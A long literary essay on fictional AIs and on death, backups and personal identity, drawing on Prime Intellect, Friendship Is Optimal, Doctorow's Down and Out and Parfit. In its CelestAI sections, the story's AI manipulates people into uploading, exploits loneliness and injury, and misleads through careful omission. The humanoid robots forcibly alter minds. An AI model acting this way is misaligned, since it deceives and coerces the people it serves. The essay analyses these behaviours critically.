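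The figure falls most, by half, when she claims that everybody will eventually succumb. She offers little support for this beyond comparing the temptation to a black hole, which isn't enough. If a fixed share of those remaining gave in each year, she would be right in the long run. At one person in ten thousand per year, about 6 per cent of the original population would be gone after 590 years and half after roughly 6,900. After 100,000 years, only one in about 22,000 would remain. But the share might fall over time, because the people most likely to give in will tend to do so early, and those who are left may be cautious by temperament or have watched a friend disappear. If 1 per cent gave in during the first century and the rate then halved every hundred years, about 98 per cent would never give in. People in Cyberspace also continue to have children, so there would always be newcomers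 who had not yet given in.

Caroline's claim that the withdrawn are as good as dead is stronger, though it is more a judgement than a fact. Williams agrees with her in his essay on the novel, saying that the story implicitly treats such people as no longer "existing", even though they still take up memory and computing time. One could reply that AnneMarie is still conscious and feels wonderful. Caroline would probably answer that nobody can talk to AnneMarie or surprise her, and that she will never want anything new. The answer depends largely on whether a life consists of how it feels or of what a person does with it, and a machine that recognises people by their requests is poorly suited to decide that.

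Even if Prime Intellect fully accepts this part of Caroline's case, it doesn't follow that it should reverse the Change. If direct stimulation amounts to death, the First Law outranks any order to provide it, so the AI could refuse, as it refused further experiments like the rabies. Caroline tells it that it will have to help because the people asking are human, but by then it has been turning down human requests of that sort for centuries. It might also try to bring AnneMarie back without her permission, since altering her against her will would be a severity-two violation, while leaving her dead would be a severity-one violation.

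The action potential doesn't obviously account for options like these. It compares one action with doing nothing, so it can favor a bad action merely because inaction looks worse. One of Lawrence's earlier machines seemed to understand this better. When a reporter asked it to choose between two drowning men, it replied that real circumstances might offer a solution that avoided the choice.

Her final sum is also doubtful because it counts deaths but ignores how long people live first. Without the Change, everyone would have died within a century or so. If everyone in Cyberspace eventually succumbs, each person is still lost only once, and much later. There are more people to lose now, but a mortal humanity would also have kept having children, who would have died in turn. An AI that counted years of life would probably have favoured the Change by an enormous margin.

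Lawrence tells Caroline twice that reversing the Change is impossible because there are not enough resources, presumably meaning that the old universe has no room for fourteen trillion people. She replies that the AI will do something, and that if the crash is coming anyway, it had better come soon. Lawrence's objection ought to have been the strongest argument against her. Trying to put everyone back would expose nearly all of them to the kind of death that the First Law exists to prevent, so it should count toward the side of the ratio that keeps the AI from acting.

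Caroline's argument is weaker than its effect on the screen suggests. She succeeds as a saboteur, by pressing a question on which Prime Intellect was already unsure. Because she is its bellwether, what she says about her own humanity may also count for more with Prime Intellect than the same words from a stranger. Lawrence offers no argument and says only that he agrees, and the figure drops from 1.12 to 1.002.

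Lawrence's last move is cleverer. He gives the order that AnneMarie and all the others like her must once have given, so Prime Intellect has to contemplate losing its own maker in the same way. Lawrence has studied the danger for nearly six centuries, and nobody would expect him to succumb to it. If even he can ask for this, Caroline's claim about everybody looks a little less far-fetched.

### Why the system cannot recover

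Lawrence has long known that a figure close to one is dangerous in itself. Acting on it may shift it slightly, back across one, which cancels the reason for the action, and the software can then get stuck in a loop. In the original machine, the program that weighed the orders would have crashed. Prime Intellect would have assigned more processors to the problem, and those would have crashed too, until it had none left.

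After it spread, Prime Intellect consisted of billions of copies in a hierarchy. A copy that fails can be restarted only by one above it, and if nothing restarts it, those below it fail as well. Lawrence says that such restarts happen from time to time, particularly when the death jockeys are acting up. The copy at the top, which has nothing above it, is also the one that reports to Lawrence and follows Caroline with such interest, so Lawrence and Caroline's conversation strains the one copy that cannot be restarted. Lawrence can't be sure that the error-handling still works as he wrote it, because Prime Intellect translated its own code to run on alien hardware at the Change and won't let him see the result.

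At 0.999, the First Law requires Prime Intellect to reverse the Change, which Lawrence has just said it cannot do. The house and the palm trees vanish, the landscape begins to spin, and Caroline's thoughts break up into symbols she can't read. She and Lawrence wake up on an Earth with no other people in sight.

In his essay, Williams leaves open what happened. The obvious reading is that the pair overloaded the AI and it broke, or that it went mad and abandoned its goals. He also suggests that they may still be in Cyberspace, in which case Prime Intellect hasn't failed but has learned that it can't rely on what people think they need. He says more firmly that the Three Laws don't distinguish short-term goals from "supergoals", the purposes that define why a system exists, and that they tie the AI to whatever people want at the moment. AnneMarie is a fair example, because the AI correctly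 carried out each small order for a stimulus, but no part of it was responsible for considering their combined effect.

The registers exist partly to serve the plot. They display the AI's doubts to three decimal places, which helps both Caroline and the reader. In his technical notes, Williams admits that he needed this sort of machine to get to the last chapter, and doubts that the makers of a real AI would understand it deeply enough to add anything like them.

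### Machines with other policies

The robots in Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) have a duty very similar to Prime Intellect's but none of its tolerance. These humanoids follow a directive to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They forbid anything risky, including driving a car, and they don't permit suicide, so they would stop a death jockey from even proposing a contract. They may operate on the brains of people who resist or remain unhappy to make them contented. Underhill, the main character, ends up sitting with his hands folded because he has nothing left to do, and he insists that he is happy because he fears what will happen if he isn't.

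The humanoids can't bring back the dead, so it makes some sense for them to act before harm occurs. But they also forbid small risks of injuries that any competent doctor could treat, and they readily alter people's minds permanently. Prime Intellect does almost the reverse. It lets people break their bodies and has orders to keep out of their thoughts.

In Stanislaw Lem's novel *Observation on the Spot* (1982), the space traveller Ijon Tichy visits a planet where one country has filled its environment with invisibly small machines that stop people from injuring each other. Nobody has to forbid attacks, because they don't work. Some inhabitants find this intolerable and look for ingenious ways to defeat the machines. They have something in common with the killers at Raven's party who pour their drinks on the floor, but the death jockeys can get hurt. Where people can't injure each other,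 the only dangerous game left is trying to break the protection, and anyone who succeeded would spoil the game for everyone else.

The television series *Pluribus*, which began in 2025, depicts a collective mind that grants dangerous requests even though it cannot bring back the dead. It forms when a signal from space causes almost all human minds to join into one. The collective is not an AI, but it behaves much like a wish-granting one towards the few people who are immune. It is desperate to please them and will not kill. One of them is Carol, a novelist whose partner died during the joining. When she sarcastically asks for a hand grenade, the collective brings her a real one. She pulls the pin, and the woman it sent to look after her is badly wounded getting rid of the grenade. Carol later learns that the collective would not like to give her an atomic bomb but probably would if she insisted.

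Being unable to undo death isn't enough to make a guardian cautious. Neither Williamson's humanoids nor the collective in *Pluribus* can undo it, but the humanoids stop people from driving because they put safety first, while the collective hands out grenades because it puts the person's wishes first. Prime Intellect also puts safety first, and the sport exists because it can usually undo a death after it happens.

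## How does the AI of Friendship Is Optimal make challenges?

Prime Intellect can leave people alone whenever intervening would do more damage than holding back, but CelestAI has no such stopping point because its goal is to increase a quantity. According to TV Tropes' *Friendship is Optimal* page, CelestAI aims to give each person the most satisfaction they could theoretically have, and it understands every uploaded mind completely. If a hard problem would satisfy someone more than a pleasant afternoon, CelestAI has a reason to supply the problem, even if no one has asked for it.

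### Values and consent

CelestAI gives challenges only to people who want them, because it satisfies each person's values. That isn't the same as giving them pleasure, though for some people it comes close. David, a lonely young man who plays the game before he uploads, values working things out, so he gets puzzles. Lars, who goes along with the plan to sell uploading because of the money, becomes a pony called Hoppy Times and spends most of his time getting drunk and having sex. CelestAI cannot judge anyone morally, so it doesn't want to improve him.

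The AI has to do everything through friendship and ponies, but this restricts challenges less than one might expect. *MLP* compares the cartoon to Japanese adventure series in which a hero and friends grow stronger by overcoming one obstacle after another. It also quotes Samuel Johnson: "life affords no higher pleasure than that of surmounting difficulties."

CelestAI needs permission to upload anyone because Hanna, its maker, wrote that limit into it, but it follows only the exact wording of the rule. It may not coerce people, but its definition of coercion lets it arrange events until uploading looks like the best option left. Consent doesn't have to be informed or even sober. Lars gets drunk at an uploading centre on a single virtual beer, and the story suggests that CelestAI was putting real alcohol into his blood to make him easier to persuade. It uses David's loneliness to persuade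 him, telling him that women at college chase bad boys and that people have lied to him about this all his life. Iceman doesn't say whether CelestAI is right, but David agrees to upload.

The rule about altering a mind is a little stricter. The person must agree in speech or writing, and must also want the change at a fundamental level. Lars is miserable for his first month as a pony before he asks CelestAI to make him enjoy being one. He then complains that it should have led him to that conclusion earlier, and it stares at him until he realises that the month was how it led him there. He would have refused at the start. So CelestAI is willing to let someone be unhappy for weeks, even though it has a remedy, if that is how to get him to consent to it.

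### A world and companions for each person

Each uploaded person lives in a shard, a separate part of Equestria that CelestAI designs around them. Some share their shard with a few other humans. CelestAI chooses the landscape, the company and the ratio of mares to stallions, which is about twenty to one in David's shard and approaches a hundred to one in Lars's. David's friend James runs a coffee shop that connects to David's shard only now and then.

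Only one person in Cyberspace can be the best death jockey, and Prime Intellect could never solve that problem. CelestAI could solve it by letting every resident come first in a separate shard, in front of ponies who sincerely admire them. Equestria also has badges and high-score boards for residents who like them. These exist to give people bragging rights and steer their behaviour, and can't be used to buy anything.

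CelestAI made most of the ponies a resident meets. They have minds of their own, and according to TV Tropes, Iceman has said that CelestAI values them as much as it values humans. They are content with their lives, but CelestAI designed them to suit somebody else. Eldraeverse's *Friendship is Optimal* (2016), a blog post by the writer of another science fiction setting, calls this horrifying, because CelestAI creates thinking beings to satisfy other people's values without checking whether those values are sane or ethical. The complaint applies with some force to challenges, because CelestAI can create a pony in trouble for a resident who enjoys rescuing people.

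### Light Sparks and his two challenges

David faces a challenge of that kind while he is still human and playing the game on a screen. He meets Butterscotch, a shy unicorn whom another pony keeps bullying. She seems to have to either put up with it or fight back, but David suggests that she block the bully. He agrees to be her first friend, and the game adds two points to his kindness score.

CelestAI runs every character in the game, though many players don't realise this at first, so it plays both the bully and the victim. The social problem it sets is small enough for a decent and fairly thoughtful person to solve in one conversation. It presumably knows that David is lonely and will like a girl who needs him. It could stop the bullying at any time, but it withholds that help. David gains a friend who later becomes his partner. If he had given bad advice or walked off, he would have lost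 very little that he knew about, and CelestAI would probably have tried again with another pony.

When David uploads and becomes Light Sparks, CelestAI gives Butterscotch her own neural network, which makes her a real person for the first time. CelestAI keeps most of her history but revises a few parts, including the constant bullying. So when David stood up for her, there was nobody to help except CelestAI, and Butterscotch's past no longer quite matches the one he remembers rescuing her from. His kindness was real, but it is hard to say who besides David benefited from it.

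His other challenge comes after he uploads, when he has to learn magic from scratch. According to TV Tropes, this is almost certainly because he valued starting that way. Magic is also useful to know. Every pony owns a chest that holds more than its size should allow, and Light Sparks mentions that someone who understood enough magic could enlarge one into a whole room.

One magic puzzle shows how closely CelestAI fits a problem to the person. Its solution refers to the Konami Code, a sequence of button presses best known as a cheat, which unlocked extra lives and other advantages in video games from the 1980s onwards. A human gamer of David's age would very likely know it, but a pony who had always lived in Equestria would have no reason to. CelestAI has apparently built the puzzle from something he already knew and left him to make the connection.

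He earns bits, Equestria's points, for this sort of insight. He compares the amounts and wonders whether an epiphany really makes him four times as happy as particularly good sex. TV Tropes mentions no penalty for failing to solve the puzzle. He would presumably lose some time and perhaps some pride, and he could try again for as long as CelestAI has matter to run on. By contrast, the planet that Lawrence built for his Task burns the people who fail it.

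### What can happen to a pony

The AI challenges ponies through difficulty rather than the threat of death. Pain in Equestria is minor, and a pony who dies will normally wake up in hospital.

*Friendship is Optimal: Veritas Vos Liberabit* (Skyros, 2015), a sequel by another writer, follows a programmer who becomes a winged pony called Mistral. In the last chapter, he stands on a high dock in a wind strong enough to blow him off, but thinks this would be no great problem for him. He checks that his wife is steady on her feet, then feels foolish for worrying.

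The wind is still a nuisance to fly in, and he would need years of practice to handle it as well as his brother-in-law does. The friends are loading an airship twice the size of any other in Equestria, with room for thirty ponies and equipped to stay away for years. They argued about its size and propulsion, had to find the money, and struggled to persuade other ponies to come. Mistral supervised the frame and the mooring, and he trusts them in the gale because he knows how much strain they can take. If the mooring failed, nobody would die, but the friends might lose a ship that took them months to build.

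A friend in Equestria may ask to die, but Skyros describes a more likely way to lose one. Mistral's friend Crystal Seed has asked CelestAI to increase the number of things she can hold in mind at once from about seven to about seventy. By his last visit, he can only half follow her conversation, and she talks almost entirely to minds like her own. He could keep up only by having the same change made to himself, which he doesn't want. Their goodbye is sadder than he had expected one in Equestria to be.

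A pony can also ask CelestAI to erase memories. Mistral considers having his memories of human life replaced with those of an equivalent pony life, but decides that he probably doesn't need to.

CelestAI can adjust even the danger that remains. Chatoyance's sequel, *Caelum Est Conterrens*, gives the game a pause button. Chatoyance explains to a puzzled reader that pausing is like turning into a ghost, because the world carries on but nothing in it can touch the player's character. The reader replies that he likes wondering what might happen while he is away from the screen and having to find a safe place to stop, so he supposes his own device would have no such button. That is a good guess about what CelestAI would do, because he values the risk of losing a character, while another player might hate it.

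### Danger outside Equestria

The serious physical danger in these stories is on Earth, among people who haven't uploaded. *Always Say No*, a sequel by Defoloce, is set when only about 55,000 humans are left. Greg, a former soldier, works for CelestAI by escorting people to uploading centres but refuses to upload himself. He survives a fire, a collapsing building, feral dogs and a booby-trapped college campus, and his injuries don't reset.

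CelestAI can't restore his body as it would a pony's, but it can often decide how badly he gets hurt. When a woman called Red Pearl has him thrown out of a window for giving a wrong answer, it reduces the damage. Later, according to the sequel's page on TV Tropes, it lets an explosion take his arm and part of his leg and blind him in one eye, because a man who is bleeding to death may finally agree to upload. A robot shaped like one of the cartoon's ponies then offers him a last chance to upload, and he ends up in Equestria.

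CelestAI permits a maiming in order to get consent, whereas Prime Intellect would have had to intervene long before the blast, because the First Law counts the injury itself as harm. CelestAI considers only satisfaction, and a few minutes of agony weigh very little against an endless life in Equestria.

Greg's main reason for refusing is that he wants to matter, not that he objects to a life without pain. He calls Equestria an amusement park and says that nothing he did there would matter, while outside he still can. He breaks down when CelestAI tells him that it has no more work for him, which shows that he means it. But CelestAI had been giving him his missions all along and had guided him to the people he saved. Many of them would have died without him, so his usefulness was real, but CelestAI could give it to him and take it away.

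### Is success rigged?

Greg's complaint leads to a more precise objection to what happens inside Equestria. CelestAI knows Light Sparks's mind completely and chose the puzzle for him. It would not have chosen one that he would fail and be miserable about. So he was certain to succeed before he started, which means he did not really win.

Whether this is fair depends on how CelestAI made him succeed. It may have matched the difficulty to his skill, secretly helped him, or altered him.

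Matching a challenge to someone's ability is harmless in most of ordinary life. A piano teacher picks a piece that a pupil can learn by spring, but the pupil plays it herself. CelestAI does the same for Greg on a long drive, when it entertains him with trivia questions perfectly matched to what he knows. He still has to come up with the answers. Suppose CelestAI predicts that Light Sparks will solve a puzzle after a week's work. He solves it himself even though CelestAI predicted it, because the prediction comes true only if he does the work. If he had been lazier or less clever, CelestAI would have made a different prediction and set a different puzzle.

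But if CelestAI fits every problem to the pony who has to solve it, ponies can't tell how good they are from how many they solve. A brilliant pony and a dull one may each solve eight out of ten. Online chess has the same difficulty, because sites pair players of similar strength, so a master and a beginner may both win about half their games. The sites get around this by giving each player a rating that takes into account the strength of their opponents.

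Light Sparks gets bits instead. The amount seems to depend on how satisfied he is rather than how hard the task was, so an easy puzzle that delights him could pay more than a very hard one he doesn't enjoy. Comparing himself with his neighbours wouldn't tell him much, because CelestAI made them to suit him. He might learn more by taking his puzzles to James's coffee shop and seeing how another human does on them.

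Secret help is more damaging. TV Tropes doesn't report any in the magic puzzle, but Greg gets plenty. He outwits Red Pearl partly because he is brave and quick, and partly because CelestAI hasn't told her that he is carrying a pistol. If CelestAI had secretly simplified Light Sparks's puzzle when he got stuck, he too would deserve less credit for his success, without knowing it.

He could ask CelestAI whether it changed the puzzle to help him. CelestAI rarely tells an outright lie, since people would stop trusting it, but it freely misleads them by choosing its words carefully and leaving things out. If he asked "Did you help me?", it might say no because it doesn't count changing the puzzle as helping him. It would be better to ask "Did you change anything about this puzzle after I first saw it?", which is harder to answer misleadingly without lying.

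The scene with Butterscotch is harder to defend as a challenge than the puzzle. Once CelestAI has set the code, opening the lock depends on David. His advice to Butterscotch works only if she takes it, and at that point CelestAI is deciding what she does. David can take credit for being kind, because CelestAI doesn't make that choice for him, but not much for the result. His later life with her is easier to defend, since she has a mind of her own by then, although CelestAI designed that mind to suit him.

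CelestAI can alter a person by adding skills or instincts, enlarging abilities, or changing tastes. When she puts a skill directly into somebody's mind, she removes the achievement of learning it, and nobody congratulates Light Sparks on being able to walk. Greg's first attempts to fly in Equestria are clumsy until he lets his new instincts take over, so he mainly has to learn to stop interfering. Crystal Seed has had her abilities enlarged, but she uses them on research that is hard even for her, and her discoveries are her own much as a tall basketball player's points are. Lars has had his tastes changed, so he enjoys being a pony without having overcome anything, and he doesn't claim otherwise.

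CelestAI could also remove boredom, and it does for some people who ask. TV Tropes gives this as part of the reason residents show little sign of tiring of Equestria over hundreds of millions of years. So Light Sparks doesn't need puzzles to stay content. CelestAI makes them because he would rather solve puzzles than have it remove his wish to solve them. That preference is probably the best evidence that his satisfaction comes from the work, though CelestAI could alter the preference too, if he agreed.

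### What would CelestAI do with a death jockey?

Iceman knew Williams's novel. At one point Hanna daydreams that her AI will discover some basic physical law and become omnipotent at once, then scolds herself for magical thinking, since ordinary computer hardware is very unlikely to hack physics. CelestAI has to gain power more slowly, by persuading people and taking planets apart. It can also read minds, which Prime Intellect's rules forbid.

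This changes how each of them responds to a request. Prime Intellect waits for people to ask and takes them more or less at their word. It leaves challenges to be designed by people like Timothy and Palmer, who sometimes design their caves badly. CelestAI predicts what will satisfy someone and can start before they have thought of asking. It can also refuse requests. A resident who asks to die has to convince it, and it might give something else to a pony who asked for the endless stimulation that consumed AnneMarie. That would protect her to some extent if CelestAI had understood her values and they led to a life most people would recognise as better, unlike Lars's values, which led to drinking.

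No death jockey appears in these accounts of Equestria, so what follows is inference. Timothy would be easy to please, because he wants to make inventive deaths and have somebody impressive take them seriously. CelestAI already lets residents fight and kill when they value it, so it could give him a shard with caves, a crowd, and a champion who appreciates diamond monofilament. It might have to raise the usual limit on pain for a performer who wanted more, and that would probably depend on whether her values really called for it.

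Caroline is a harder case. No designer in Cyberspace can give her back "the inky unknown", but CelestAI could. It can remove a person's memories with their consent, so it could ask her permission once, make her forget the request and the existence of any AI, and leave her to face what she would believe was the end. Afterwards it could restore her life and memories. This would be the most authentic exhibition anyone ever put on. But it would also resemble her time in the nursing home, which she has been angry about for nearly six centuries, and CelestAI might well judge that she wouldn't be glad of it.

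Her deeper objection is that an AI provides everything, and a better exhibition would make that worse. CelestAI could respond by giving her a rebellion to lead, with a tyrant who falls at the end, since it often lets people think they are beating it while they do what it wants. Or it could wait, as it did with Lars, until she was unhappy enough to ask it to take the objection away.

Both plans require Caroline to upload first, and she might never agree. CelestAI can fail to persuade someone, as it does with the last man on Earth, who dies before it can convince him. She could spend her remaining years as Greg did, in a ruined country where a fall can still kill her, and wonder after each narrow escape whether CelestAI had arranged it.

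## What can still be lost when death can be undone?

Caroline could lose the rest of her life in a fall in that ruined country, while in Cyberspace she would lose a few minutes and suffer some pain from the same fall. Expected loss, the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by how much the person would lose, is a rough way to compare the two.

Suppose, for illustration, that a climb has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing a climber who otherwise has 40 years to live. Forty years is about 14,610 days, so her expected loss is about 14.6 days. This is an average over 1,000 climbers, of whom 999 come home and one loses all 40 years. If an AI would restore her from a stored copy made 30 days earlier, she would lose a month of memories by dying instead of 40 years of life, and the expected loss would fall to about 43 minutes, plus the pain of the fall. If she keeps her memory up to the moment of death,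 as the death jockeys normally do, the only losses are the pain and the time.

| Protection | What a death takes | Expected loss per climb |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 years of life | 14.6 days |
| Copy one year old | a year of memories | 8 hours 46 minutes |
| Copy 30 days old | a month of memories | 43 minutes |
| Copy one week old | a week of memories | 10 minutes |
| Memory intact | pain and time | no days of life or memory |

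The table counts a forgotten day as a day never lived, which is debatable. It also holds only if people go on taking the same risks. In *Down and Out in the Magic Kingdom*, Doctorow (2003) imagined a society where they take more. No AI runs it, but when someone dies, doctors grow a clone and load it with the person's last backup. Some people die a couple of dozen times a year. Julius, the narrator, gets a weekly reminder to make a new backup. Someone who backed herself up weekly and died 24 times a year at random moments would lose an average of three and a half days each time, or 84 days a year.

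Even a remote chance of permanent death is a large expected loss for a person who would otherwise live forever. A one-in-a-million chance of losing a million years is an expected loss of one year, 25 times the mortal climber's. If figures like these are right, Prime Intellect was reasonable to forbid any repeat of Caroline's rabies experiment.

### Pain and time

Undoing a death does least to remedy the pain that came before it. Palmer ends his exhibition by leaving Caroline badly injured in a field, where she takes several more hours to die. Afterwards she tells the audience that the last part was a bit of an anticlimax. One could try to add those hours to the table by asking how many days of life someone would give up to avoid them. Answers would vary widely, and Caroline's might be negative, because pain is part of what she comes for.

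Even immortals can lose time that matters, because other people carry on while they are dead. Julius, who is more than a century old, lives at Walt Disney World, where groups of volunteers run the attractions and compete to take them over. A young woman shoots him in the park. He wakes up four days later, insists on going to work, and finds that a rival group led by a woman named Debra has already closed the Hall of Presidents to rebuild it. Debra had wanted him dead because of the confusion it would cause, and his four-day absence gave her the time she needed.

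### Memories since the last copy

Julius first dies shortly after his sixtieth birthday, in a diving accident in Cuba. The backup he is restored from is a few weeks old, so he has to piece the accident together from his companions' dive logs. As far as he can tell, he lay down in the backup clinic and then got up again. It takes him most of a year to stop feeling that the world is playing a joke on him, and he finds it hard to be with his old friends. Measuring his loss by the age of the backup would count only the missing weeks and leave out these effects.

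At 72 he has a stroke during a hockey game. He has been careless about making copies, so this time he loses most of a year of memory. He loses almost none in the murder, because the killer waits until his victim has just made a copy.

Memories can also disappear when no one has died. Julius was once married to a musician named Zoya, or Zed, whom he met on a space station. After a year with him on Earth, she had a breakdown, and doctors restored her from a copy made before the move. She read his summary of what had happened since, then decided to go back to an even older copy, from before they met, which removed eighteen months of memories in all. A month later he saw her on the station, playing the piano with another man, and she didn't recognise him. Zed presumably felt fine, but Julius still remembered the marriage and had nobody to share the memory with.

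The obvious remedy for a stale copy is to make copies continuously. In *Cory Doctorow* (Stross, Worrill and colleagues, 2003), an online discussion with Doctorow about the novel, the science fiction writer Charlie Stross gives the example of Greg Egan's *Schild's Ladder* (2002). By his account, Egan's characters continuously send updates of their minds to storage light years away, so they wouldn't lose any memories even in a supernova. At worst, they would presumably lose the last few moments before death, which they hadn't yet sent.

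With distant storage, a person loses less memory but more time. If the storage is five light years away, the last update takes five years to get there, and the restored person needs at least five more to get home. Distant storage may not be permanent either. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Egan, Greg*, the novel depicts an expanding region of the universe with different physical laws, which at first seems purely destructive. Storage in its path would be safe only until the region reached it.

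### Damage to the mind

Zed's doctor said her brain was sound and the trouble was in her mind, so a new body with the same memories would have been just as ill. The old copy cured her because it lacked her memories of the year that had made her ill, but she also lost everything else from that year. Prime Intellect preserves a person's memory up to the end, including this kind of damage. That is why AnneMarie's perfect health does her no good.

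Restoration can also injure the person restored. After the murder, the doctors give Julius a defective brain interface, the device that makes his copies. It fails on and off for weeks and then causes a seizure. The standard treatment is to restore his last copy into another clone, but this would erase about two months of his memory, including all his plans for saving his favourite ride. He refuses and has the interface destroyed instead.

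From then on he can't make copies, so each day he lives is another day he would lose if he died. At the end of the novel he is writing an account of the past year by hand, as a letter to whoever wakes up with his name.

### Standing and trust

Doctorow's characters have replaced money with Whuffie, a running score of how much other people respect them. Julius's score rises slightly after he is murdered, because people feel sorry for him. Over the following months he sabotages Debra's attraction, quarrels with his colleagues and loses nearly all his Whuffie. One morning the hotel lift doesn't come when he presses the button, and people in the lobby won't look at him. A new clone would wake up with the same score, because the score depends on what other people remember.

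The death jockeys' ranking works the same way. After their match, Caroline's body is restored at once, but Timothy has lost face in front of his admirers, and Fred congratulates her on putting Timothy in his place. Prime Intellect could heal any injury to Timothy, but it can't make the crowd forget the match without their permission.

Trust is harder still to restore. Julius's best friend, Dan, spends most of the novel looking after him and then admits that he arranged the murder. Debra proposed it and promised to raise Dan's score in return. Dan asked Jeanine, a young woman who trusted him, to fire the gun. By the measures in the table, Julius lost only a few minutes of memory and four days. But the murder also set off the suspicion and quarrels that led to him losing his home, his girlfriend and his job. Only Julius could forgive Dan, and he does so almost at once.

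Debra had protected herself by reverting to a copy of herself made before she planned the murder. When Dan accuses her in public, she stays calm because she has no memory of the plan. Her guilt is debatable. The woman who planned the murder no longer exists in any form that could regret it, but she planned it to benefit the restored Debra, who then took over the Hall of Presidents. The others don't debate this for long, and Debra leaves with hardly any Whuffie.

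### People who did not agree

A death jockey asks for what happens to her, but Julius never agreed to die, and restoring him to life doesn't give him back that choice. Jeanine's part is less clear. She pulled the trigger willingly, but Dan says she was a little confused at the time, and she didn't ask him why he wanted it. Zed agreed to her first restoration during brief lucid moments under sedation, when she was hardly in a good state to decide to give up part of her life.

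Williams describes a stranger case. In the pit, Caroline killed the dog that gave her rabies. She had assumed the dog was a simulation. Centuries later she asks, and Prime Intellect explains that it found a real rabid dog in its static record of the old Earth and made a living copy, because this was less work than simulating one. When she objects, the AI replies that it treats animals much as people did before the Change. This is true but a weak defence, because the dog could not have understood a Death Contract, let alone made one.

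### Did the player die after all?

All of this assumes that the person who wakes up is the person who died. If she is someone new who only believes she is the climber, the climber has lost her 40 years, and the expected loss goes back to 14.6 days. If the climber thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that restoration produces somebody else, her expected loss rises by about three and a half hours, nearly five times the 43 minutes for lost memories. A death jockey expects to die in every match, so the same doubt about the same 40 years would add 146 days per match.

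After the murder, Julius says he is as good as new, and Dan remarks that some people would say he *is* new. Julius answers that he feels like himself and that nobody else claims to be him. His first reason is weak, because a copy who wrongly believed he was Julius would feel the same way.

Everyone with serious objections to restoration in Doctorow's world refused it and died a generation ago. Doctorow defends this in the discussion, arguing that people would adapt or die, and that those who grew up with backups would worry about the question only briefly, as adolescents. Another participant, who posts as Scraps, says that even after a hundred restorations he would know that he was dying each time. Doctorow is probably right about what people would come to believe, but a society made up entirely of mistaken copies would believe the same thing just as confidently. Timothy's 116 recorded deaths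 can't settle the question for the same reason, since he would remember surviving them even if he were a mistaken copy.

Philosophers have several answers. One is **bodily continuity**, the view that a person is a living body, or at least a living brain, and lasts as long as it does. On this view, an AI that restarts someone's heart saves her, but one that builds her a new body makes somebody else. Julius would have died in Cuba at sixty, and the narrator would be the third clone to use his name. In Williams's novel, Caroline has some sympathy for this view. She tells Lawrence that her body has always defined her, and that her personality seemed to change whenever she became pregnant, old, sick or young again. Lawrence replies that Prime Intellect thinks of the person as the mind.

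Gradual change makes it hard to base personal identity on bodily continuity. Stross points out that the body is always replacing its own molecules. He then imagines replacing brain cells one at a time with chips that do the same job until nothing biological is left, and asks when the person stopped being herself. Jamais Cascio had already argued in the same discussion that continuity is what counts. He said that someone who wakes in the morning has nearly all the same atoms as the night before, while a restored clone has no such link to the original. He would accept a transfer that moved a mind gradually without interrupting it.

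Egan's novel opens with Cass living in a body two millimetres high because her space station is short of room. If survival requires bodily continuity, the original Cass may have died when she took on that body. The consequences would be even worse in Cyberspace, where everyone's original body presumably ended at the Change. The jockeys would all be copies already, and each could lose her own life at the next match.

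**Psychological continuity**, a view that goes back to John Locke, suits the jockeys much better. It holds that a person survives if somebody later has her memories, intentions and character, linked to hers by an unbroken chain. On this view, a player who remembers her match to the end has survived it, while one restored from an old copy has survived with a gap in her memory.

But two people could pass this test at once. Although Julius has been through three restorations, when the doctor offers to "retire" his failing body and start up a clone, he says he won't let the doctor kill him. Cascio wouldn't die to make room for a copy either, though he would happily be restored after an accident. If the clone woke up while Julius was still strapped to the bed, both would have a claim to be him, but two men can't be the same person. Defenders of the view usually add the condition that there be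 only one successor, which Prime Intellect's rule against duplicates happens to enforce.

Derek Parfit thought this condition showed that **identity is not what matters** in survival. It makes a person's survival depend on whether someone else exists, perhaps far away, which seems strange. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he imagines a machine that scans him on Earth and builds a replica on Mars. In one version the scanner leaves him alive but fatally damages his heart, so he will die within days while the replica carries on his life. Parfit accepts that the replica is a different person. He still concludes that dying this way is about as good as ordinary survival, because what matters is the psychological connection, though the two usually come together.

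On Parfit's view, a jockey can leave open whether she died and ask how much of her carries on, which is a matter of degree. Someone restored with her memory intact loses very little, while Zed, who lost eighteen months of memory, lost rather more. But the same measure applies to people who never die. Dan doubts that anybody would still be recognisably human after ten thousand years. Caroline at 690 may have less in common with the old woman in the nursing home than a restored climber has with the one who fell. If so, she has lost more of herself by living for centuries than by dying in exhibitions. She would dispute this, because she has spent most of that time refusing to forget.

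Scraps raises the natural objection to Parfit without mentioning him. Scraps would gladly leave a copy for the people who love him, but he asks how it would benefit *him*, since he won't be there when it wakes. Parfit would answer that there is no further fact about "him" beyond the body and the connected experiences. Many people find this impossible to believe, and Parfit admitted that he had trouble continuing to believe it himself.

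### Pain that nobody remembers

An AI could also erase the memory of the pain. Doctorow's clinic does something similar by accident. Julius wakes up calm and cheerful because the doctors have adjusted his brain chemistry, and he sees his own murder through Dan's eyes, in memories taken from Dan's backup. If only what stays with him counts, he died painlessly, even though someone was conscious when the shot hit.

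Parfit describes a patient who needs an operation without anaesthetic, after which the doctors will make him forget it. He wakes up and can't tell whether he had a ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation later today. Most people in his position would hope they had already had the ten-hour operation, since the pain would be over. A jockey about to start a match is in the same position as the patient if his operation is still to come. A promise that she will forget the pain doesn't make it any shorter, so it counts in full until it has happened.

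Caroline wouldn't want the erasure anyway, because she felt robbed when the rabies destroyed her memory of the end. Without the pain, she could tell Timothy what was wrong with his cave but not what being in it was like.

A less stubborn player might accept. Someone who remembers a terrible match can decide never to do it again, but if the AI removes the terrible part, she will have only pleasant memories to go on when she makes the next contract, and she will probably sign. Julius wonders how many times Debra has done something dreadful and then wiped it from her memory. A player could ask the AI how often she had begged it to stop, but she would have no particular reason to.

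## Why do some characters refuse to be brought back?

A player who didn't trust her own pleasant memories could stop signing contracts. Some characters in related stories instead keep the danger and refuse to be restored. Others have no interest in danger and want to die. The two groups can be hard to tell apart because either may refuse a stored copy. But a climber who wants danger is delighted to get home, while someone who wants to die would be disappointed to survive, at least at that moment.

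Death jockeys set out to die, but they expect to be brought back and to discuss it afterwards. Timothy would presumably have been horrified if Prime Intellect had left him dead in his own tunnel.

### Rafting without a copy

Iain M. Banks set *Look to Windward* (2000) in the Culture, a civilisation so rich that nobody lacks anything. AIs called Minds guide and protect its long-lived humans, whom Glenn (2020), in *Diamond Age 75 (61)*, calls thrill-seeking. One Mind looks after Masaq', a ring-shaped artificial world. Masaq' is famous for extreme sports, such as rafting down a river of lava, and these occasionally kill someone.

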